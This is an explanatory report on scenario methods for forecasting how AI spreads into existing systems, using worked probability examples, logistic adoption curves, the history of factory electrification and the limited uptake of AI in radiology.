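# Scenario methods for forecasting how AI spreads into existing systems

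## What has to be forecast: capability, adoption and system change

Scenario methods are ways of preparing for an uncertain future by describing several versions of it and considering them together. Planners use them for artificial intelligence (AI) because its effects depend on two things that are both hard to predict: what AI systems will be able to do, and how far hospitals, firms, schools and governments will adopt them. These organisations already work without AI, using their existing staff, rules and equipment, so a forecaster can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about how a hospital will use it.

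*Capability* is what an AI system can do, under test or in principle, whether or not anyone uses it. *Adoption* is the use of a capability by a given person, firm or institution, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population over time. The *incumbent system* is the set of organisations, workers, rules and equipment that a technology enters. *System change* means redesigning that system around the technology, rather than using it for one task within the old design.

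Scenarios in which AI fails or transforms everything are easy to write. In a third kind, the *confined branch*, the capability works and people use it for a few narrow tasks, but the system does not change. A confined branch is surprisingly hard to tell apart from a slow transformation.

### Three stages

E-books are a familiar example. The capability existed by 2008, when a handheld reader could store and display a novel well. Adoption then grew fast. Publishers Weekly's *E-books boost sales from the AAP* (2011) put e-books at about 1% of US trade sales (books for general readers) in 2008, 3.2% in 2009 and 8.3% in 2010, among the companies that reported figures. This growth did not lead to the system change that some people forecast, in which printing presses and bookshops would soon close. PIworld's *Are eBook sales reaching plateau?* quoted a vice president of the research firm Bowker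 who said growth had gone "from exponential to incremental". In 2025 print still brought in 76.3% of US trade revenue, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report*.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, divides AI's path in much the same way. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Capability existence* is the moment such a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when widely used products and workflows include it. *Societal transformation* begins when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security on a large scale.

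Much of the public debate about AI timelines conflates these stages. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, as Sarma and colleagues point out. They also argue that safety rules should respond to capability, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, while labour and education policy can wait until economic effects appear.

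The same review cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some of the 69-year gap. But they also list the gap among the survey's framing effects, where a change of wording changes the answer. The survey results don't show how much of the gap comes from each, so it is a poor guide to how long experts think diffusion would take.

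Clear definitions do not end the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced expert disagreement mainly to what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less to how soon it would arrive.

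One reason for that disagreement is that AI can be widely adopted without system change. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) shows how, using a model of an organisation that makes two decisions. In its running example, a retailer must choose what to recommend to a customer and what to keep in stock. Without AI, the shop recommends its best-seller to everybody and stocks its shelves to match. With AI, the recommendations get better but vary from customer to customer. If the staff who order stock aren't told what will be recommended, they keep ordering best-sellers, and some good recommendations are for products the shop doesn't have.

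What happens next depends on how tightly the two decisions are coupled. In a *modular* firm, each decision earns something even when the other goes wrong, so AI can cover its cost at one desk. In a tightly coupled firm, AI adds little until the two sides begin to communicate, and after that it adds more than it would in the modular firm. The organisations with the most to gain may therefore be late to show any gain, because they have to reorganise first. In IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, Goldfarb calls the one-desk use a "point solution", as opposed to a "system solution", which involves new workflows. A confined branch is a scenario in which AI is used only for point solutions.

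### Scenarios, branches and forecasts

Climate scientists have had to distinguish carefully between scenarios and forecasts, and their usage also applies to AI. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the UN's climate science panel (IPCC), defines a scenario as a "coherent, internally consistent, and plausible description" of a possible future. Such a description becomes a forecast only when someone labels it the most likely one.

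A *scenario set* is several such accounts, built to contrast with one another. Each account is a *branch*, distinguished from the others by stated conditions. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, describes the usual method as choosing some factors, giving each a few possible values, and combining them. Two factors with three values each make nine scenarios, and the number grows quickly as factors are added. A study by Kilian and colleagues, which Convergence Analysis reviews, had 15,116,544 combinations from 14 factors and used expert forecasts and a clustering method to reduce them to four. Planners who want a short list from the start use only *critical uncertainties*, the factors that are both very important and very uncertain.

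A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of some outcome on the assumption that one branch comes true. An *unconditional forecast* takes every branch into account, weighted by how likely each seems. The rule of total probability joins them:

P(outcome) = sum over branches of P(branch) × P(outcome given branch)

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, want to estimate the chance that in ten years a country's insurers will employ fewer than half as many claims handlers as they do now. They agree on three branches but disagree about the numbers.

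| Branch | Ana: chance of branch | Ana: chance jobs halve in it | Ben: chance of branch | Ben: chance jobs halve in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI never becomes reliable enough | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| AI is reliable but settles only small claims | 50% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| AI is reliable and insurers reorganise around it | 30% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

Ana's unconditional forecast is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.70, which comes to 27%. Ben's is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40, also 27%. But Ana thinks reorganisation is unlikely and would cause severe job losses, while Ben thinks it is likely and would cause milder ones. If insurers do start to reorganise, Ana should raise her forecast to 70% and Ben only to 40%. The forecasting platform Metaculus also points out in *Introducing conditional pairs* that identical forecasts can hide different beliefs about how events are linked.

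The arithmetic works only if the branches do not overlap and together cover every possibility. A scenario set written to stimulate discussion need not meet either condition, and nobody can average it into a forecast until someone fills the gaps and attaches probabilities. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave both kinds of forecast, using three branches for the pace of AI progress.

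*Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, warns that conditional forecasts describe correlation. Ben's 40% is the chance that jobs halve in a world where insurers reorganise. Such a world may differ from today's in other ways too, so a minister cannot use the figure to predict what would follow from forcing insurers to reorganise. The guide also suggests checking whether forecasts differ between branches, because if they hardly do, the condition that separates the branches has little bearing on the outcome. Metaculus scores only the conditional forecast whose condition came true, so Ana's forecast for the small-claims branch can be tested only if that branch happens.

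### The adoption curve

Within a branch, a forecaster still has to say how adoption moves over time. It usually starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Economists have described this S-shape with the logistic curve since the work of Griliches in 1957 and Mansfield in 1961, as *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) recounts. The formula is:

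A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of possible uses that adoption has reached at time t, in years. K is the *ceiling*, the highest share that adoption ever reaches. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs. Adoption multiplies by about exp(r) each year while it is low, or about 1.8 when r is 0.6. The midpoint t0 is the year in which adoption is at half the ceiling and growing fastest. The function exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

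The same technology could have a confined future, in which use stops at 20%, or a wide one, in which use continues to 90%.

| Year | Confined (K = 20%, r = 0.6, t0 = 5) | Wide (K = 90%, r = 0.55, t0 = 8.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| 7 | 15.4% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 65.1% |

The two futures are practically the same for the first four readings. At a share of 4.6%, a random survey of 1,000 firms would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way, more than ten times the difference between the columns in year 3. By year 10, one technology has stalled at a fifth of its possible uses, while the other has reached two thirds.

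A low ceiling with an early midpoint can produce almost the same early figures as a high ceiling with a late one. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 beside it that the formula reduces to roughly K × exp(−r × t0) × exp(r × t). The ceiling K and the midpoint t0 then affect the result only through the product K × exp(−r × t0), which is 1.00 for the confined curve and 0.96 for the wide one.

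Acceleration does not distinguish the two curves either, since both columns accelerate through year 3. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) quotes US Census figures showing that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods and services rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4.0 points in the year after, which is consistent with the early part of either curve.

The e-book figures show how unstable a fitted ceiling can be. The only logistic curve through 1.0%, 3.2% and 8.3% levels off at about 22%. But the 2008 figure was only "about 1%". A value of 0.9% would lower the ceiling to 17%, and 1.15% would raise it to 51%. In 2011 those three numbers gave no reason to prefer 22% to 51%, although 22% looks good with hindsight, since print's share in 2025 leaves less than 24% for e-books, audiobooks and everything else.

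Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, treat this as a general failing of S-curve forecasts. Early data contain a lot of information about growth but very little about what will eventually slow it. In one experiment, they took a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, sampled five noisy points before the midpoint and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate in advance. These averages make the method look better than it is, because the estimates assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that any single estimate is far less certain than the average of 500. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) uses a different method and similarly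 finds that, without late data, an extremely wide range of ceilings fits.

Forecasting is harder in real populations because early adopters may not resemble later ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. The large groups differed in immunity and incubation time, but the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging. AI adoption is similar in some ways. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports that adoption among these large companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Technology firms have moved very aggressively and the others slowly, though faster than before. A curve fitted to the early years therefore reflects technology firms more than other firms.

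Some modellers avoid the problem by fixing the ceiling, K, beforehand, which is reasonable where there is a natural limit. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) sets K to total electricity consumption, and no source of power can supply more than that. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a model of how quickly workers can adapt to AI, also fixes the ceiling, at 100% adoption. Its scenarios differ in how fast adoption rises, but all of them reach 100%. That may suit a study of adjustment, but the results are not evidence that AI use will spread everywhere.

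A fixed ceiling can also be too low, because new capabilities open up new uses and raise the limit, which a single logistic curve cannot represent. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls this "low ceiling bias" and addresses it by adding together three curves for three successive waves of AI, each with its own ceiling. Forecasters then have to guess three ceilings instead of one.

### What a confined branch must specify

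Sandberg and colleagues' main remedy is to use knowledge of the field from outside the data series. Anyone writing a confined branch therefore has to say which tasks AI will do, how high its use will go, what will keep it at that level, and what observation would prove the branch wrong.

The forecast "AI will play a limited role in insurance claims" cannot be proved wrong, because it doesn't define "limited". A testable version might be that in ten years AI will settle household and motor claims under £1,000 without a person, and no others. In this scenario, those claims account for 20% of claims handlers' hours, and AI is limited to that share of the work because the law requires a named employee to approve any larger payment. The scenario is false if AI does more than 25% of the work in any year.

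Measured adoption depends on the unit. If every insurer used AI, but only for small claims that made up 20% of the work, adoption would be 100% by firm and 20% by work. Surveys of whether a business uses AI at all, such as the Census's, therefore cannot refute a scenario branch in which AI does only a small share of the work, however high their figures go.

The 25% threshold has a weakness of its own, which is that it takes a long time to bite. On the wide curve above, use passes 25% only after about six and a half years. The named tasks and the named cause allow earlier tests. If AI is doing 3% of the work in year 2 and a third of that consists of large claims, the branch is already in trouble, whatever the total. Suppose instead that parliament repeals the approval rule and AI still handles only small claims. The ceiling has survived, but the explanation for it was wrong, and the forecaster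 has lost the reason for expecting it to last. (A forecast of a low ceiling may also put firms off the investment that would raise it, an instance of *reflexivity*, the effect of a forecast on the behaviour it forecasts.)

The cause of the ceiling also determines how better AI would affect the branch. If insurers hold back because the system makes too many mistakes, the ceiling should rise as mistakes become rarer, and the forecaster needs to state the error rate at which the branch no longer applies. A ceiling that comes from a legally required signature might last through several generations of models. Sarma and colleagues similarly call for plans to include concrete triggers for reassessment, tied to observable indicators. One of their examples is AI automating more than half of AI research, which should prompt anyone planning on a long timeline to reconsider.

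Nobody on either side made a forecast of this kind for e-books. When e-book sales levelled off, a historian argued in LSE's *What's the matter with ebooks* (2015) that the plateau was "in part a mirage", citing better smartphones and new subscription services, and expected e-books to predominate in far less than forty years. Print was still well ahead in revenue a decade later. This is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because "far less than forty years" is not a specific deadline.

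## Electric motors in factories, 1880 to 1930

Forecasters who expect AI to spread slowly most often point to the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half of factory power until about 1919, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since applied it to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*.

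### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine drove every machine in a steam-powered factory. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and shorter shafts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

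Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For about a decade, most manufacturers who bought a large motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Its power came from a dam upriver, but the mill floor stayed as it was. Keeping the shafts made sense at the time because owners understood them and had to change only the power source.

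In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors across perhaps 40 shops. A department could start and stop independently, and its machines could face in any direction. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved at most 1% of costs.

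*Unit drive* put a separate motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive. A shared motor had to meet only the average load of its group, while a machine's own motor had to meet that machine's peak, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. Manufacturers paid for it because they could then place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the belts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so factories could be lighter. They could also be built on a single storey, as the economist Hal Varian notes in a passage quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

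Devine quotes a 1901 summary of manufacturers' experience by F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University. Output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The manufacturers who reported to technical societies were well ahead of ordinary practice, so these gains were probably not typical.

Devine's national figures show when the gains arrived:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
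|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The electric share of factory power more than doubled from 1909 to 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12%. Output per hour rose by 72% in the following decade, even though the electric share grew by less than half.

Arithmetic explains part of the lag. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after its use passes 50%. But this effect is far too small to account for the faster productivity growth of the 1920s. If electrified production costs a fraction s less than the old kind and makes up a share A of output, average cost is 1 − sA times its old level, and productivity is 1 / (1 − sA) times its old level.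 If s is 20%, productivity rises by 6.3% as A goes from 25% to 53%, and by 5.9% as A goes from 53% to 78%, so this effect alone would have produced similar growth in the two decades.

Each motor seems to have added more to productivity in the 1920s than before, but other causes seem to have contributed too. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. He had to infer this from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies, because nobody had collected comprehensive data on how factories distributed their power. The census counted horsepower without distinguishing motors that turned old line shafts from motors on redesigned floors. Surveys of how many firms use AI similarly don't distinguish firms that have added it to existing work from firms that have reorganized around it.

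*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) from 1919 to 1929. By these estimates, at least half of the growth had other causes.

### Why factories waited

David's main explanation in 1990 was sunk capital. In a passage that Pethokoukis quotes, he blamed the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". The owner of a working steam plant had already paid for it and would switch only if the savings from electricity covered the whole cost of new equipment, while anyone building a new factory had to buy some power system anyway.

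Damron tested this with state records on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, and new mills led adoption. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 lacked electricity. Three of those had taken over an old factory, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

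Factories also depended on investment by toolmakers and power companies. Toolmakers had built their machines for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range to unit drive, according to Devine, but a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a "trend". Power companies had to grow too. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

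Few people knew how to use the new equipment well. According to a 1950 article in Westinghouse Engineer, there were few application engineers around 1900, when the main question was whether a motor was big enough to turn the line shaft. David argued that architects and engineers had to work out the details of the new factory design in many industries and places before it could spread. Some electricity companies supplied the expertise themselves. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free.

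A factory that made only part of the change may have gained very little. Damron found that mills that adopted electricity raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison of full and partial electrification is weaker evidence than the 10% figure because it does not adjust for lasting differences between mills, and better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely. It also compares only power sources, so it does not show which mills had moved their machines.

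### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models what happens when firms invest in things that national accounts measure poorly, such as new processes and skills. If a factory's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the owner takes ten of them off production for a year to plan a new layout, output might fall to 90. Measured output per worker then falls by 10%, although the factory may have gained a plan worth ten units. When the ten return to production, all 100 workers make 108 units a year in the new layout. The accounts record a 20% rise from the low point, although output is only 8% higher than it was at the start.

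On a graph, measured productivity dips below its true path and later climbs steeply, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to US computer hardware and software and estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. In the working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004 and judged the effect of AI-related investment to be small but growing.

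This is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that a technology has failed, but it doesn't justify expecting a boom. If the ten workers had produced a useless plan, output would have dipped by the same amount and no recovery would have followed. David (2000) makes a similar point about the resources firms put into "blind alleys", technologies and ways of organising work that they later abandon. The forecaster has to look at what firms are building during the dip.

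### Redesign or cheap power?

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) disputes the usual story, arguing that factories reorganised quickly once they could get cheap electricity, and that most couldn't get it.

Their test uses the geography of early electric power. Hydroelectric plants produced cheap electricity, but companies could not yet send it far at a reasonable cost. Industries that had used a lot of power before electrification had the most to gain from it. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore took census data for 1890 to 1940 on large urban counties and compared industries in this way:

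Effect = (growth of high-energy industries − growth of low-energy industries, near hydropower) − (the same difference, far from hydropower)

"Growth" means growth in output per worker since 1890, and "near" means within 70 kilometres. The subtraction removes the effects of anything that helped every industry in a county, such as a good harbour, or helped one industry everywhere, such as a new machine.

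By 1900, high-energy industries near hydropower had gained about 4% on low-energy ones, beyond the difference between them elsewhere. The gain reached about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. The same industries soon had more capital per worker, a wider variety of occupations and fewer craftsmen, so they had changed how they worked as well as what they paid for power. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, ignoring location, the gains did not appear until 1930. A slow national transition can therefore consist of fast local ones that start at different times.

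David's price figures fit this account. The real price of electricity fell 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Damron also found that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify.

The evidence for the gain is stronger than the evidence for its early date. Fiszbein and colleagues used a 1912 map to locate hydropower plants, so some of the counties they count as near a plant may not have had one nearby in 1900. When they used only the 44 plants known to exist in 1900, the results were much noisier, though they still found gains by 1920. Their findings are also compatible with sunk capital having delayed adoption, since new mills in North Carolina took up electricity sooner than old ones. Cheap power seems to have been necessary for adoption, but owners of old factories had reason to wait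 even when they could get it.

The two explanations suggest different scenarios for AI. If reorganisation was the main obstacle, cheaper and better AI will speed up adoption only a little. If the main obstacle was the supply of cheap power, the precedent gives less support to forecasts of slow diffusion, because a firm with an internet connection can already buy AI at much the same price as its competitors.

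### Technologies that stayed in their niche

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call a motor turning the old line shaft a point solution, and unit drive in a building laid out around the flow of work a system solution. Group drive was somewhere in between. A forecaster in 1900 would have seen mostly point solutions and could not have told from the number of motors whether the others would follow.

Frank Geels, who studies how technologies replace one another, describes the same problem from the side of the existing system. He calls that system a *regime*, meaning equipment, skills, suppliers, rules and habits that support each other. New technologies usually begin in a *niche*, where some users value them enough to put up with their faults. A niche technology may replace the regime if it improves and outside pressures weaken the regime. It may also stay in its niche or become an add-on to the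 regime.

Electric motors had a niche in printing, where clean and steady power mattered. Printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of all factory motor capacity in 1889, when motors provided less than 0.5 percent of factory power. Motors later spread to other industries, though many technologies remain confined to a niche.

The dedicated word processor worked and offices used it, but it never became the centre of a redesigned office. It was a computer built only to produce documents such as contracts, purchase orders and insurance forms, and it had one of the largest markets for task-specific computers in the 1970s. David (2000) recounts how personal computers rapidly displaced it in the mid-1980s because buyers thought them more flexible. The personal computer did not immediately bring a redesign either. Many firms used it as a terminal for their existing mainframe, which David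 compares to the group-drive factories that added motors without rearranging the floor.

Some ways of electrifying factories were eventually abandoned. Electric line shaft drive had become uncommon by the end of the First World War, although a shoe factory in Maine kept it until 1962. Group drive lasted longer, and an engineer at General Electric was still recommending it for many uses in 1926. The people who installed these systems saw them as competing designs, though histories of the "electric factory" tend to pass over them as steps toward unit drive.

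The history of steam power shows that even near-universal adoption need not lead to redesign. Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of factory drive capacity and had largely replaced water wheels. Devine notes that the switch from water to steam brought no new way of distributing power and no changes in factory layout comparable to those that came later. Steam did allow factories to move away from rivers and run all year. Whether that counts as system change depends on whether the system is the factory floor or the location of industry, so forecasters need to specify which one they mean.

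### What a forecaster can take from the case

Electrification is most useful to scenario writers as a source of signs that redesign has begun. Several appeared well before the productivity surge. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company opened a factory in Connecticut with shops in six separate wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with line shafts. By 1901 equipment sellers had shifted their main promise from lower coal bills to higher output. Toolmakers were altering their lathes by 1904, and after 1915 the great majority of new cotton mills used electric power. A scenario writer can look for similar signs with AI, such as new firms organised differently from old ones, or suppliers redesigning their products around it.

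These signs do not show when the surge would come. The Keating factory opened more than twenty years before it. In 1904 an engineer named G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines. He was right about the direction of change but expected it far too early.

The case also does not provide a single rate of adoption. Electricity went from under 5% of factory power to 78% in thirty years, but only 10% of American farms had it by 1930. The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Motors passed half of factory power in 1919, which was 40 years after Edison's lamp, 36 years after the first factory motor and 27 years after Westinghouse began selling alternating-current motors. A forecaster who applies a 40-year lag to AI has to decide which event in AI corresponds to Edison's lamp, and could choose a date in the 1950s or in the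 2020s.

Close numerical matches don't solve this problem. David (2000) found that the share of factory power from motors driving tools and machinery grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, while computers' share of the services of business equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. He warned that such resemblances are probably coincidences. He thought the precedent could show that it was too early in 1990 to give up on computers, but not that a surge in productivity was bound to come.

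The hardest limitation to overcome is selection bias. Electrification is famous because it transformed manufacturing, so it can show only that a transformative technology may start slowly. It cannot show how likely a technology that has started slowly is to become transformative, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

Some invented numbers show how different these are. Suppose 20% of technologies that find a useful niche eventually transform the system around them. Suppose 90% of those start slowly, but so do 80% of the ones that never leave the niche. The chance that a slow starter will transform the system is then:

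(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 22%

A slow start has raised the estimate by only two percentage points. Signs of redesign could raise it much more. If they appear early in 60% of the technologies that transform a system and in 10% of those that do not, seeing them raises the chance of transformation from 20% to 60%.

The 20%, the 80% and the 10% cannot be estimated from electrification, since all three depend on technologies that stalled. The word processor and the e-book are examples of such technologies, but choosing them with hindsight is no better than choosing the electric motor that way. A fairer method would be to select technologies by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as taking every new machine advertised in a trade journal in a given year, and to trace what happened to each one. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing historians of technology into AI forecasting,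 and building this sample would be a good first project for those historians.

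## Radiology: a capability that stayed in narrow use

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would be better than radiologists at interpreting X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Ten years later, hospitals have many AI tools for reading images but are short of radiologists.

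### The forecast and its outcome

Hinton's statement combined several forecasts. The claim that AI would outperform radiologists is about capability. In a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he remembered it as a forecast of adoption, in which "radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore" after about five years. The advice to stop training radiologists concerns the whole profession. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there in 2016, says the prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it.

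The capability forecast was the most accurate. The researcher Deena Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,104 AI devices for radiology, about three quarters of all the medical AI devices it had authorised, according to figures collected by IntuitionLabs.

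Many hospitals use these devices, with little effect on the work. The best figures are British, because every radiology department in the UK answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three quarters of departments used AI, and over half used it to help interpret images. Nearly three quarters of the departments that used it for interpretation said it had not changed their workload. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists in the United States used AI at all.

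Despite Hinton's advice, the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

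The Royal College of Radiologists puts the UK's shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, up from 29% in 2024. This figure reflects a professional body's estimate of how many doctors safe care requires, rather than the number of jobs hospitals are trying to fill, and 38% of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025. The US figures are better evidence of demand because employers there are advertising the posts and paying more to fill them.

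Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. Training takes five or six years, so if programmes had stopped admitting doctors in 2016, no new radiologists would have qualified after about 2022. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton said in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. Without a new date, the revised forecast is hard to test.

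### What kept AI in narrow use

Most radiology devices look for one finding in one kind of image. A device that checks a chest CT for lung nodules will not report a broken rib, so the radiologist still has to look at the whole scan. Mousa notes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans. Such devices can even slow the work down. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that somebody has to check all the detections to find the false ones. This seems the most likely reason so many British departments use AI and notice no difference.

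A model's performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals it was not trained on, which may use different scanners and record data differently. Among devices authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. A careful hospital therefore has to check each device on the hospital's own scans before relying on it.

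An earlier generation of radiology software shows that good test results can mislead. In the 1990s, trials suggested that computer-aided diagnosis helped radiologists find breast cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays). The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid an extra $7 per screening mammogram for its use. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of US mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer than clinics without it. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

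One problem was that radiologists trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who read films with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because readers took the lack of a prompt to mean that the film showed no cancer. Judged by adoption alone, the software would have looked like a success, since its use had spread to three quarters of mammograms in about a decade.

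Rules about approval, payment and liability mean that a hospital using assistive software must still pay a radiologist to read every scan, however accurate the software becomes. Makers of assistive tools need only show the FDA that their product matches one already on the market, but the FDA demands much more of software that works without a doctor. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone, because one fault could harm many patients at once.

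A few products have overcome these obstacles. IDx-DR examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, and no doctor has to read the image. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, it rejects poor photographs, and its maker compensates clinics for damages caused by its errors. These arrangements suit a single test with a yes-or-no answer better than a chest CT.

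Radiologists also do much besides reading images. A 2012 study of radiologists on staff at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The figure is old, and radiologists who work from home for reading services probably spend far more of their day on images.

The last cause Mousa gives is that demand for scans grows when radiologists can read them faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity at one Vancouver hospital rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. No radiologists lost their jobs. From 2000 to 2008, imaging per insured American rose 60%, partly because doctors ordered more scans when they could get results in half the time.

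Whether demand for scans could absorb the time that AI saves depends on whether a radiologist's other duties grow with the number of scans. Suppose AI halves reading time from 36% of the week to 18%. If all the other duties grow in proportion to scans, 22% more scans will fill the week again. If the other duties are fixed, as teaching might be, filling the week would take twice as many scans. US caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which is enough in the first case but far too little in the second.

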